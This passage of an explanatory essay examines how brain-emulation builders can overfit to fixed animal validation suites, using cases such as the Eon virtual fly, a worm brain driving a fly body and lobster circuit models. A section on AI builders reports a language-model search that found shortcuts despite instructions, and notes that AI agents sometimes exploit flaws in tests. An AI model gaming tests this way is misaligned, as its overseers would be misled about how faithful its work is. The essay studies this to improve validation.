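# Overfitting to a fixed set of animal tests when validating brain emulations

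## What an animal validation suite is and what a pass is meant to show

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's behavior by reproducing the internal causal dynamics behind it, at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has yet produced a complete one for any animal. Researchers who hope to emulate human brains eventually mostly plan to prove their methods on animals first. They would emulate a worm, then a young fish, a fly and a mouse, and check that each emulation does what the animal does. A validation suite is the set of tests that an animal emulation must pass before anyone trusts its method further.

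The builder of an emulation, whether people or an AI system, will usually know what the tests are and can keep adjusting the emulation until it passes. These changes may raise the scores without making the emulation more like the animal in untested situations, which statisticians call overfitting. Few people have written about overfitting in animal emulation specifically, so most of the evidence comes from brain modeling, statistics and machine learning.

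### Emulations, connectomes and interfaces

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap whose definitions the field still uses, took the word "emulation" from computer science. A simulation, in their usage, mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that lead to those results. They also give a formal version. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, and let I be its input. The state changes, and produces an output O, according to

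x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X(t), update rule F and readout G. The model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F also equals the brain's update rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of states. The match in outputs must not come from the form of G.

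That last condition matters a lot for animal tests because an emulated animal that moves always has a readout. Its interface is the part of the model that turns body signals into neural input and neural output into movement. A model fly walks only because someone decided which neurons drive which joints, and how strongly. If those decisions account for most of the skill, the walking can look right even when the emulated brain is wrong.

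*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Only questions outside the diary reveal this difference. The report treats faithfulness as a separate matter that researchers have to measure against the animal, because a model can have all the right kinds of parts and still be inaccurate.

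Most emulation projects would start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses (the contacts through which neurons pass signals). To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections often tens of nanometers thick, image the sections with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron through the stack of images with software and human proofreaders. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how useful connectomes are. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate on the question between Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon at Columbia University.

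Much of what determines a brain's activity is missing from the wiring map. Electron microscopy reveals little about which chemical transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors are on the receiving side, or which ion channels a neuron has. These molecules help to set how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires. The map also lacks measured signal delays and chemical modulation, the slower and more diffuse signaling by which substances such as neuropeptides change how whole circuits behave. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons but more than 300 neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the signals often took routes the wiring did not predict, partly because some signaling bypasses the synapses.

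Some of these gaps are narrowing. In one part of the mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse is a reliable guide to its strength. But builders still have to supply many of the missing numbers by measuring them in a few cells, borrowing them from other species, or adjusting them until the model's activity or behavior looks right. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that has been modeling *C. elegans* since 2011, had direct recordings for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels and inferred other parameters from related channels in other organisms.

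### From worm to human

Sandberg and Bostrom set out the classic version of the staged plan. Their first whole-organism target is an animal with a fixed set of neurons, such as *C. elegans*. The next is an invertebrate that learns, such as a snail or an insect, followed by a small mammal, a large mammal and a human. If experimenters train the insect before scanning it, they can check whether the emulation retains the training. Emulating mice or rats would show that the approach works on mammalian anatomy, and emulating larger mammals would give evidence on how well individuality, memory and skills survive. Once researchers have an automated pipeline from tissue to working model, they expect the main remaining problem to be scaling up techniques that have already worked on small brains.

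Zanichelli and colleagues survey five organisms in much the same progression. The table below summarizes their account of the field as of September 2025. Its neuron counts for the larger brains are May 2026 figures from the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Seattle.

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten connectomes, from different individuals | crawling and basic sensory responses in a simulated body |
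| Larval zebrafish | over 70,000 | whole brain imaged; reconstruction under way | eye-movement circuits; reflex swimming with moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain, in both sexes | whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimeter of visual cortex | a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimeter of cortex, mostly not proofread | feasibility runs near full scale with simplified neurons |

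The zebrafish figure is the number of neurons that one current benchmark scores, so it is a lower bound. According to the Allen Institute, scientists think full emulations of the zebrafish and fly brains could arrive in three to eight years, and that a human one will likely arrive in a few decades.

The plan relies on the inference that a method that worked on animals will work on humans. A fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, a mouse 500 times as many as a fly, and a human more than 1,200 times as many as a mouse. In a worm or a larval fish, researchers can record from a large share of the neurons while the animal is alive and use the recordings to set the model's parameters. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will be able to do this for a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. Their strategy is therefore to learn from small animals how structure determines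 function, then apply those rules to mammalian connectomes. An error in the rules that the animal tests missed would carry over into every larger brain, where there would be far fewer recordings to expose it.

How well a pass supports a conclusion depends on the conclusion. If a fly emulation passes its suite, the testers have directly observed that it does those tasks. The pass is evidence of general fidelity, meaning agreement with the fly across situations nobody tested, only if the tested situations are a fair guide to the untested ones. They are not a fair guide if the builder adjusted the model to them in particular. For the staged plan, a pass must show that the same methods of scanning, inference and fitting will yield faithful emulations of brains nobody has tried yet.

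Either conclusion can be true without the other. For example, a builder might spend five years correcting a single worm emulation by hand until it is faithful in every respect, and still have no method to apply to a mouse.

The usual reason for optimism is that a model that copies a mechanism should work beyond the cases its builder checked. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, make this argument with weather forecasting. A statistical rule based on the last few days and a detailed mechanistic simulation of air currents may give similar forecasts, but Linssen and Koene expect the simulation to generalize better to conditions nobody adjusted it for. They also point out that a model is only meant to work within a given range, and that its construction doesn't guarantee useful predictions outside it. Both points seem right,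 but the argument from mechanism helps an emulation only if its mechanism is the same as the animal's, which is what the tests are meant to establish.

### Proposals for a suite

There is no agreed suite, only proposals at different levels of detail and some early software. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standardized evaluation criteria among the field's main challenges.

The oldest proposal is a ladder of success criteria from Sandberg and Bostrom. Its lowest rungs concern data: an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that joins them. Three further rungs concern the running model, and an animal suite could address all of them:

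- A functional brain emulation produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as a state of slow-wave sleep.
- A species-generic emulation produces the full range of behavior and learning capacity typical of the species. (The authors wrote this one with humans in mind.)
- An individual emulation is more similar in its activity to the original brain than to any other brain. If the original was an animal, people who knew that animal should be able to recognize it.

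The top of the ladder concerns social roles, consciousness and personal identity, and the paper mostly sets it aside. The criteria are standards with no list of tasks or pass marks. Nobody could check the "full range" of behavior, so any real suite would have to sample from it.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how closely an emulation should match the original. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that two copies starting from almost the same state soon drift apart. A perfect emulation of a mouse would not repeat the mouse's movements second by second, and the mouse itself would not repeat them if it started again from almost the same state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which a model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation is then practically indistinguishable from one of the courses the original might have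 taken.

The same variation sets a noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given how much real animals vary between trials and individuals. Suppose a fly turns toward a certain odor on 80 of every 100 identical trials, and nothing measurable beforehand distinguishes the other 20. A model that predicts each turn will then be right at most 80 percent of the time in the long run, so it would be unfair to fail it for missing 90. But allowing for variation also lets some wrong models pass, because the more an animal varies, the more models fit within its variation.

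Much of the roadmap's validation chapter concerns the steps of the pipeline. It proposes comparing coarse models against the most detailed one available, to find how much detail a builder can drop before noticeable effects appear. It also proposes testing reconstruction methods on artificial tissue, where the true wiring is known.

Zanichelli and colleagues want a suite that combines several kinds of test. One is the prediction of neural activity, as in ZAPBench, a benchmark for larval zebrafish. Another is behavior in a simulated or robotic body. Other researchers have suggested an "embodied Turing test" for this, which compares a virtual animal with a real one. A third is causal perturbation, in which experimenters switch chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and check whether the emulation reacts as the animal does. Perturbation is useful because models with different parameters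 often fit recordings of undisturbed activity equally well, and an intervention may show which of them has the causes right. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave room for measures that nobody has invented yet.

OpenWorm already does a modest version of this. The project uses SciUnit, a software framework for testing models against experimental data, to compare its simulated worm's movements and neural activity with movement tracks and neural recordings from real worms. The simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot yet reproduce the full range of a real worm's behavior, which includes following chemical and temperature gradients and learning from experience.

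For human emulations, Linssen and Koene propose a legal and ethical framework that would recommend a minimum set of standardized tests. They define fidelity as the degree to which the emulation's profile of results on such tests corresponds to the original's. Some tests would measure network dynamics, including how often neurons fire, how the intervals between their spikes are distributed, how strongly their activity is correlated, and how the network responds to stimuli. Others would measure behavior, from maze performance and manual dexterity to memory for particular events. Each test should give consistent results and measure what it is meant to measure. Linssen and Koene concede that no canonical battery exists and that nobody knows which scores would be adequate, and they call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity.

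Their paper also contains a tension relevant to overfitting. They write that the metrics should show correspondence with the original and are not scores to improve. An emulation of a dyslexic person, for instance, should be dyslexic. Yet they mainly intend the battery to guide design. Builders would try different levels of detail and different parameters, look at the results, and optimize for the highest fidelity their budget allows. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it is also tuning, in that builders choose parameters, interfaces or model variants in light of test results. Once they have done this, the battery's results are no longer independent evidence that their choices were right.

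Some software already exists for the fruit fly. Cho released flybench, version 0.1.0, in 2026. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) describes it as a behavioral benchmark for simulations of the whole fly connectome, with two kinds of control. A control is a deliberately wrong brain model that goes through the same tests as the model with the measured wiring. One kind has shuffled wiring, and the other gives every neuron different partners but keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections. If a control does as well as the model with the measured wiring, the score is no evidence that the measured wiring matters.

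Scrambling a brain can also introduce new features. Park let simulated foraging agents evolve for 600 generations, some with a compressed fly connectome and others with randomized versions of it. The two standard ways of randomizing sent between 10.6 and 10.7 percent of the output from the smell receptors straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012 percent in the fly's wiring. That shortcut helped the agents find food. Fitness averaged over the whole run, which was Park's registered main measure, showed no detectable difference, but by the last evaluation the agents with the fly's wiring were about 0.2 fitness units behind both kinds of scrambled agent. When Park scrambled only the interior of the brain and left every connection from the senses and to the motor neurons in place, the average gap fell within the 0.10 units that Park had set as the bound for equivalence.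 These agents were evolving rather than taking a fixed set of tests, so the result doesn't evaluate flybench itself, but it does mean that designers of a suite have to choose the controls as carefully as the tasks.

### Why anyone would want the suite fixed and public

There is a strong case for publishing a test suite and keeping it fixed. If every group tests its emulation on tasks of its own choosing, nobody can tell whether a new fly emulation is better than an earlier one. Zanichelli and colleagues point to ImageNet, the collection of labeled pictures that gave computer vision a common dataset and a common score. It made progress measurable without settling what intelligence is, and they argue that even an imperfect standard is better than subjective or incompatible ones. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and few groups in a field that small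 have the resources to design a thorough set of tests from scratch. Shared tests with known failures would also help researchers decide which data to collect next.

A public suite also protects against vague claims. Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a technology which exists only in theory invites hand-waving, and they borrowed a remedy from the writer Nick Szabo called "falsifiable design". It holds that anyone who proposes such a technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them, and that no one should base an important decision on a proposal without such a list. A public suite partly meets this requirement because everyone can read the tests in advance. A builder cannot pick a recording of the emulated mouse behaving well and call that the test, and outsiders can repeat the tests.

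These arguments are most convincing when the suite is used to track progress. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves expect each benchmark to drive progress until its limitations force the field to replace it. Some overfitting is tolerable for that purpose, since a slightly inflated score still shows roughly who is ahead. The staged plan would use the suite for the more demanding task of deciding whether a method is ready for a larger brain and eventually a human one. That decision depends on the false pass rate, the probability that an unfaithful emulation passes the suite.

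The false pass rate depends on how builders use the suite as well as on the tests themselves. Suppose a suite catches 19 out of 20 unfaithful emulations when their builders have never seen it, which is a false pass rate of 5 percent. If builders can instead run the suite as often as they like and change the model after every failure, some emulations that would have failed will pass without being any more faithful, even though the tests are the same. Faithful emulations were likely to pass anyway, so a pass now distinguishes them from unfaithful ones less well, though how much less is an open question.

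## How known tests come to shape the emulation

Test results can influence an emulation only through the parts that its builder is free to change. A connectome leaves many of these parts unspecified, and giving the brain a body adds more. The table below covers a fly emulation from the finished wiring map to the published result and gives an example at each stage of how a builder might respond to a failed test.

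| Point | What the builder can change | Possible response to a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Global synaptic scaling | one number for how strongly every synapse acts | raise it until sugar makes the feeding neurons fire |
| Neuron parameters | thresholds, delays, whether a transmitter excites or inhibits | lower the threshold of a cell type that stays silent |
| Sensory interface | which neurons a stimulus activates, and how strongly | make an odor activate its receptors more |
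| Motor readout | which neurons control the body, and how strongly | double a steering neuron's effect on turning |
| Body controller | how commands become joint movements | retrain it on the gait that looked wrong |
| Test environment | layout, stimuli, length of a trial | move the food closer |
| Choice of runs | which trials and behaviors to show | show feeding and leave out escape |

Some of these changes may make the emulation more like a fly's brain, but a change can raise the score without doing so. Lowering a cell type's threshold, for example, could correct an error in the model or compensate for an error somewhere else.

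### How much freedom a brain model leaves

The brain model behind the best-known fly demonstration leaves its builders fairly little room. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave all 127,400 neurons the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Input from other neurons raises or lowers a neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back toward a resting level, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold. When neuron j fires, it affects neuron i in proportion to

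w(j,i) = s(j) × n(j,i) × W_syn,

where n(j,i) is the number of synapses from j to i, s(j) is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W_syn is the strength of a single synapse.

Shiu and colleagues took the threshold, the delays and the other constants from earlier work, which left W_syn as the only free parameter. They set it to 0.275 millivolts. At that value, making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second drove a motor neuron called MN9 to roughly 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the tube a fly feeds through.

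This is tuning, but a single number leaves little room for overfitting. When Shiu and colleagues raised or lowered W_syn by 30 percent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, 95 and 90 percent of the model's predictions stayed the same. Other researchers can still reset the number for their own purposes. *From perception to valence*, a study of how flies come to treat sweetness as good, adjusted W_syn to make taste signals spread more or less widely through the connectome.

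The modelers' assumption about glutamate, which they did not count as a free parameter, had larger effects. About 24 percent of the fly's neurons probably release glutamate, which can excite or inhibit other neurons in flies. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it inhibits. When they tried the opposite assumption, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false positive rate in one set of predictions rose from 1 to 16 percent. They had independent evidence for their choice from earlier experiments, but a modeler without such evidence could pick whichever assumption scores better.

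### The Eon Systems fly

In early March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues toward slices of banana, stops to clean itself as dust builds up, then walks on and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then announced on social media that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's technical account of March 10, makes much more modest claims.

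The team, which included Philip Shiu, mostly joined existing parts. The brain was the model just described. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 independent joints, whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real one. The two run in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model computes its response.
3. The interface reads a few neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "turn left" or "groom".
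4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. Its movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The brain and body therefore exchange signals only every 15 milliseconds, which Eon Systems concedes may be too slow for some behaviors.

A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain toward the body. Eon used a handful of them as controls. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and certain antennal descending neurons start grooming. Feeding depends on MN9. Earlier experiments link all of these cells to these behaviors, so the selection was reasonable. But Eon also had to decide how sharply the fly turns for a given firing rate and how strongly a given stimulus excites the sensory neurons. It chose these mappings by hand and described them as somewhat arbitrary. It did not report how many it tried or why it settled on these,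 so outsiders can't tell how much the look of the video influenced the choice.

Once a command leaves the brain, body controllers take over. Eon slightly modified controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate the walking of real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, do this work, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* in the newsletter Preserving Hope. Eon's fly has none of these neurons. The company compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict well where the car will go without modeling the engine. The comparison is fair for predicting where the fly goes, but it also implies that a test of the fly's gait would mostly test the controllers.

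The visual system had the opposite problem, since it was present but hardly influenced what the fly did. Eon ran a separate published model of the fly's visual pathway and fed its activity into the brain model, but the company itself called this activity somewhat "decorative". A behavioral suite would have given nearly the same score even if the visual model had been badly wrong.

In the feeding scene, the fly eats when sugar activates its taste neurons and these activate MN9. Shiu and colleagues used this response to set W_syn. Unless Eon changed that setting, the scene largely repeats the calibration and is weak evidence that the brain model is right about anything else. Grooming is better evidence, because nobody set W_syn to produce it.

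The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, made the broadest criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). It argued that a body model that can already balance, walk and groom can hide the brain model's errors. If the brain model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the body's controller smooths it into a step, and the viewer sees a fly walking. On this view, even a random number generator or a model of another animal's brain could produce what looks like fly behavior. The foundation also suspected that the environment was "railroaded", meaning that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

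Carboncopies Foundation supported the claim about random signals with a diagram and reported no experiment. (The Transmitter reported that other researchers did get a network based on a worm's connectome to move a simulated fly body, two weeks after Eon's announcement.) Taken literally, the claim is too strong for a well-designed test, because a simulated fly driven by random signals would sometimes groom when there was no dust, and comparing dusty and clean trials would reveal this. Preserving Hope offered a comparison that is harder to dismiss, in which a script of three rules replaces the connectome. The script makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, and the script would also respond to dust at the right times.

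Eon Systems did not submit its fly to any validation suite. The company wrote that the model covers a small subset of the senses and a handful of behaviors, that its neurons are highly simplified, and that it largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It also warned against treating the results as proof that wiring alone can reproduce all of the fly's behavior. But a future suite could easily consist of scenes like Eon's, and a builder who knew that could adjust each part of this system until it passed.

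### Flies that play video games

On September 3, 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released the wiring map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*). It has over 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which Eon's fly lacked. Within days, hobbyists were connecting it to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes several hobbyist projects. One developer used frames from the shooting game Doom to stimulate sensory neurons, and stimulated two dopamine cells whenever the player took damage, hoping the fly would learn. Another had a fly brain play Super Mario 64, and Mario jumped around and repeatedly bumped into walls. A third trained a simulated fly to strike the poses of the song "Y.M.C.A." in response to four tones.

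One example is a simulated fly that played Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its creator said that it was overtrained on one track and did not generalize to others. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concluded that the fly made little use of what it saw. Viewers could not have known this from the video. A test using only that track would have given the fly a high score, but a second track was enough to reveal the problem.

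Most of the demonstrations whose source code Mineault could find lacked a working loop from sensation to movement. Some had a very flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, and others used training to adjust the connectome model itself. Mineault remarked that the connectome was irrelevant in these cases.

Real flies don't play Beat Saber, so most of the skill in these projects must have come from the training and the interface. That is fine for jokes and experiments, but if training can make a fly connectome do things that no fly does, it can presumably also make an inaccurate connectome reproduce real fly behaviors.

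### Four routes from the tests to the model

Builders can train an emulation directly on the tests, pick the highest-scoring of many variants, add special handling for the tested situations, or report only the tests that the emulation passed.

Training is the most direct way that known tests shape an emulation, and it is standard practice in much of machine learning. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FlyGM, a controller whose internal connections follow the fly connectome. They first trained it to imitate an existing controller that had no connectome, using only successful runs of more than 100 steps as examples. Then they rewarded it for walking and flying well. The wiring stayed fixed, but training could adjust the encoder that turns sensations into neural input, the decoder that turns neural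 output into movement, a set of numbers for each neuron, and the shared rule by which neurons update. They scored FlyGM on the same kinds of walking and turning it was trained on.

The real wiring helped. When walking straight at 2 centimeters a second, FlyGM had an average angle error of 5.0 degrees. A version with rewired neurons, trained the same way, had an error of 7.8 degrees, and an ordinary neural network without a connectome had an error of 6.8 degrees. On the sharpest turns, the errors were 8.3, 13.6 and 13.9 degrees, respectively. But a suite that tested only straight walking, with a pass mark of 10 degrees, would have passed all three.

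Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory in FlyGM, whereas Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory in their model. At least one of the two models must therefore have the wrong sign for many connections. FlyGM still produced walking, so if the error is in FlyGM, training compensated for it. That compensation is useful in a controller, but in an emulation it would hide a mistake about the brain.

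Choosing by score can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a laboratory tries 40 settings for how strongly DNa02 turns the body and keeps the one that scores best on the suite's odor-following test. The setting now depends on the test. The same thing happens more slowly when a team abandons designs that scored badly and builds on those that scored well, perhaps over several years.

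Builders can train on the tests or choose models by score without intending to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning needs some task to reward, and the tasks in a respected public suite are an obvious choice. An engineer whose model fails a test is supposed to find out why and fix it. A builder may make a hundred such fixes, each defensible, and end up with a model that scores much better on the suite than its resemblance to the fly justifies.

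Special handling means the model has a component that works only in tested situations. The three-rule script is an extreme case that an honest builder would be unlikely to submit, but milder cases can arise unplanned. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. ERA wrote a single forecasting program for a benchmark of 28 datasets. The program included several preset configurations for different kinds of data, one of them with the holidays of six countries. This feature is sensible, because holidays affect many of the things people forecast, but it doesn't help with data from other countries. A fly emulation could similarly acquire a correction that applies only to the odors in the suite.

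Selective reporting changes only what outsiders believe about the emulation. Eon's video showed walking, grooming and feeding, but not escape from a looming object, which the team had not yet implemented in the body. The company disclosed this, but many more people saw the video than read the explanation. A fixed suite prevents selective reporting if builders must publish every result, but it also makes it easier to train on the tests, choose by score and add special handling.

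### When the builder is an AI system

The closest experiment to an AI building an animal emulation comes from Google. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated larval zebrafish, so that the researchers knew the true circuit and could check the AI's answer against it. The fish watched moving stripes under four conditions, and the task was to predict the activity of 36 neural units. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a program to do this, and a search procedure had it revise the most promising versions, up to a limit of 500. The search scored each version on data from three of the conditions, and the researchers held out the fourth.

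The best program was nearly perfect on new data from the three familiar conditions, with an error almost ten times lower than that of established forecasting methods. Its performance dropped sharply on the fourth condition. It also modeled the circuit incorrectly, because it made little use of the connections that carry visual signals to a group of 24 units and predicted those units from their own past activity.

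The instructions had warned the language model that the test would include visual patterns absent from the training data, and that the model it wrote must capture the underlying causal rules and not memorize. But the search kept whichever programs scored best on the familiar conditions. Telling an AI builder to aim for general fidelity may do little if its search rewards something else.

An AI builder could differ from a human one in at least three respects, including how much information it has about the likely tests. Aygün and colleagues gave ERA summaries of published methods, and language models are usually trained on much of the scientific literature. People who design a test suite for fly emulations will probably draw on famous experiments about feeding, grooming, navigation and escape. An AI system trained on descriptions of all these experiments could anticipate much of the suite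 even if nobody showed it the list. This is an inference, since no one has tried it with an animal emulation.

An AI system can also try thousands of interfaces and keep the one that happens to suit the tests best, whereas a human team might try a few dozen before running out of time or patience. Aygün and colleagues report that ERA's scores typically stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 versions, and that it cut the exploration of a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. Oversight is easier in one respect, because ERA's search stores every version and its score. A tester who obtained that record could count the attempts, whereas a human team may not remember all of its own.

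The third is whether people can check the result. Lueckmann and colleagues printed the code of their best program, which is only a few pages long, and still could not match its operations to parts of the circuit. The program computed its predictions in an abstract space of 256 dimensions. With a real fish, they would not have had the true circuit for comparison. People may also choose not to look at the code. The Super Mario fly's creator wrote that GPT Astra, an OpenAI model, had produced all of it. AI agents also sometimes exploit flaws in the tests, and this would be hard to spot in a design that nobody understands.

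The same experiment also gives grounds for optimism. When Lueckmann and colleagues told the language model which connections existed in the main circuit, but not their strengths, the search found a much better program. It recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition, cut the error in the inferred connections more than thirtyfold, and performed well on the fourth condition. Emulation projects start from a connectome, so they would already have this kind of constraint. However, the hints also included functional facts that a wiring map might not reveal, such as that swimming changes how quickly certain neurons respond. The simulated recordings were also complete and free of measurement noise, unlike recordings from living animals.

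### When tuning is legitimate

A connectome leaves out so many numbers that a ban on all tuning would rule out modeling. Shiu and colleagues fitted one number to one known response, and experiments then confirmed many other predictions the model made. Setting a parameter with some of the data and testing the model on the rest is ordinary good practice.

Heavy optimization doesn't always lead to overfitting to the data it uses. In a genetics task, Aygün and colleagues had ERA improve its programs on one dataset and then scored them on a public benchmark's six other datasets. Of 87 methods, 40 did better than every published method on the leaderboard. Both stages used the same measures, so this doesn't show that the programs would do well by some other standard.

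A builder who already has a good measure of fidelity has little reason to tune the emulation to the test suite. For example, a team might have many hours of whole-brain recordings from a larval zebrafish as it hunted, slept, fled and explored. The team could work on matching the recordings and would pass the suite as a side effect. Builders who plan to move to a larger brain also have a practical reason to find their own mistakes early.

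How reassuring this is depends on how well the team can measure fidelity. The search in the zebrafish experiment was optimized to match neural activity, which seems like a direct measure of fidelity, but it still found shortcuts because the activity came from only three conditions. A team with broad recordings and a firm wiring constraint would be in a better position. A team working on a mouse would have recordings from only a small part of the brain, so the behavioral suite might be its best measure of fidelity, and it would then be tuning toward the suite even if it cared only about fidelity.

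## Wrong brain models that pass behavioral tests

Tuning toward a test suite produces false passes only if some wrong brain models can behave like the animal. Many can, because different combinations of wiring, connection strengths and neuron properties can produce the same behavior. An observer who sees only the behavior can't tell which combination produced it.

### Many circuits with one rhythm

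The classic demonstration uses a circuit far smaller than a worm's brain. A cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls muscles in a lobster's stomach. Three groups of its neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no effect to near-total control of the receiving neuron, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

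About 20 percent of the circuits (4,047,375) fired their bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the real rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, and required each circuit to be within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all of them. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the original set.

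The stricter test removed almost nine tenths of the circuits but hardly narrowed the range of settings among the rest. All 150 combinations of neurons still appeared, and six of the seven synapses still took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. For each of three passing circuits, Prinz and colleagues also collected the others that came within 10 percent of it on all 15 features. These groups contained between 207 and 633 circuits, and most of their synapses still varied over the whole range.

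One likely reason is that the 15 features overlap. All of them can be calculated from six timings: the period, the three burst lengths and the two gaps between bursts. A validation suite with 50 walking tests could have the same weakness, since a model that gets the basic gait right might pass nearly all of them.

Some of these circuits may not be wrong. The properties of the same neuron differ severalfold between real lobsters, so an unusual circuit could occur in a real animal. General fidelity depends mainly on whether circuits that agree under one condition also agree under others. Prinz and colleagues simulated only one condition. They suggested that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work under the chemicals that modulate the real ganglion, but they did not test this. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a later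 modeling study of the same rhythm, kept only circuits with similar timing and the same order of events. Seven of the circuits' 15 parameters still spanned more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

A connectome would not have solved this problem. Prinz and colleagues varied synapse strengths and neuron properties, which wiring maps show only in part, and they never added a connection that the lobster lacks.

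### The digital sphinx

The lobster circuits at least had the right wiring. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a brain from the wrong species can pass too. They put a worm's brain in the body of a fly, partly as a warning about how people interpret demonstrations like the Eon fly. It works in four steps:

1. In the simulated fly body, 148 sensors report the angles of the legs and body and how fast these are changing.
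2. A random projection passes the signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so that each neuron receives an arbitrary mixture of them. A neuron that detects chemicals in a real worm may receive leg angles here.
3. The signals spread through a model of the worm's 302 neurons. Synapse counts set the strength of each connection, and the neuron's transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits.
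4. A separate artificial neural network, the decoder, reads the worm's motor neurons and turns their activity into forces for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning to make it imitate the joint movements of real walking flies. They left the worm's connections and the random projection unchanged. The simulated fly walked with lifelike joint angles and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs and have fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

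The simulated worm neurons were active in regular cycles because the body's sensors fed every step back to them. An observer who looked for neural activity that matched the gait would have found it, and might have mistaken the neurons for a walking circuit.

Brunton and colleagues attribute the result to the decoder's flexibility. In their view, the worm connectome only supplies varied signals from which the decoder can construct almost any movement. They wrote that a randomly connected network would do equally well, but they did not test one.

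eLife published *The digital sphinx* with three public reviews. The journal's editors called the evidence for the paper's basic claim solid, but the reviewers raised objections. The first asked for an experiment that the paper lacked, replacing the worm's brain with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. Without it, nobody knows whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. The second and third pointed out that walking is rhythmic. Worms also crawl rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm-generating circuit, and the same method might fail with visual navigation or with keeping track of a heading.

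The third reviewer also asked how anyone could have known the model was wrong if it had contained a fly brain with sensible sensory connections. This is the most serious question for a validation suite, because a builder will always submit the right species in the right body. Everyone knows the sphinx is wrong because they know where its wiring came from, but they could not have detected the error from its walking.

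None of these objections affects the main conclusion. One wrong brain model that walks well is enough to show that realistic walking does not establish that a model is faithful. But we can't tell from one case how often wrong models pass behavioral tests, or which tests they would fail.

### Counting the wrong brains that pass

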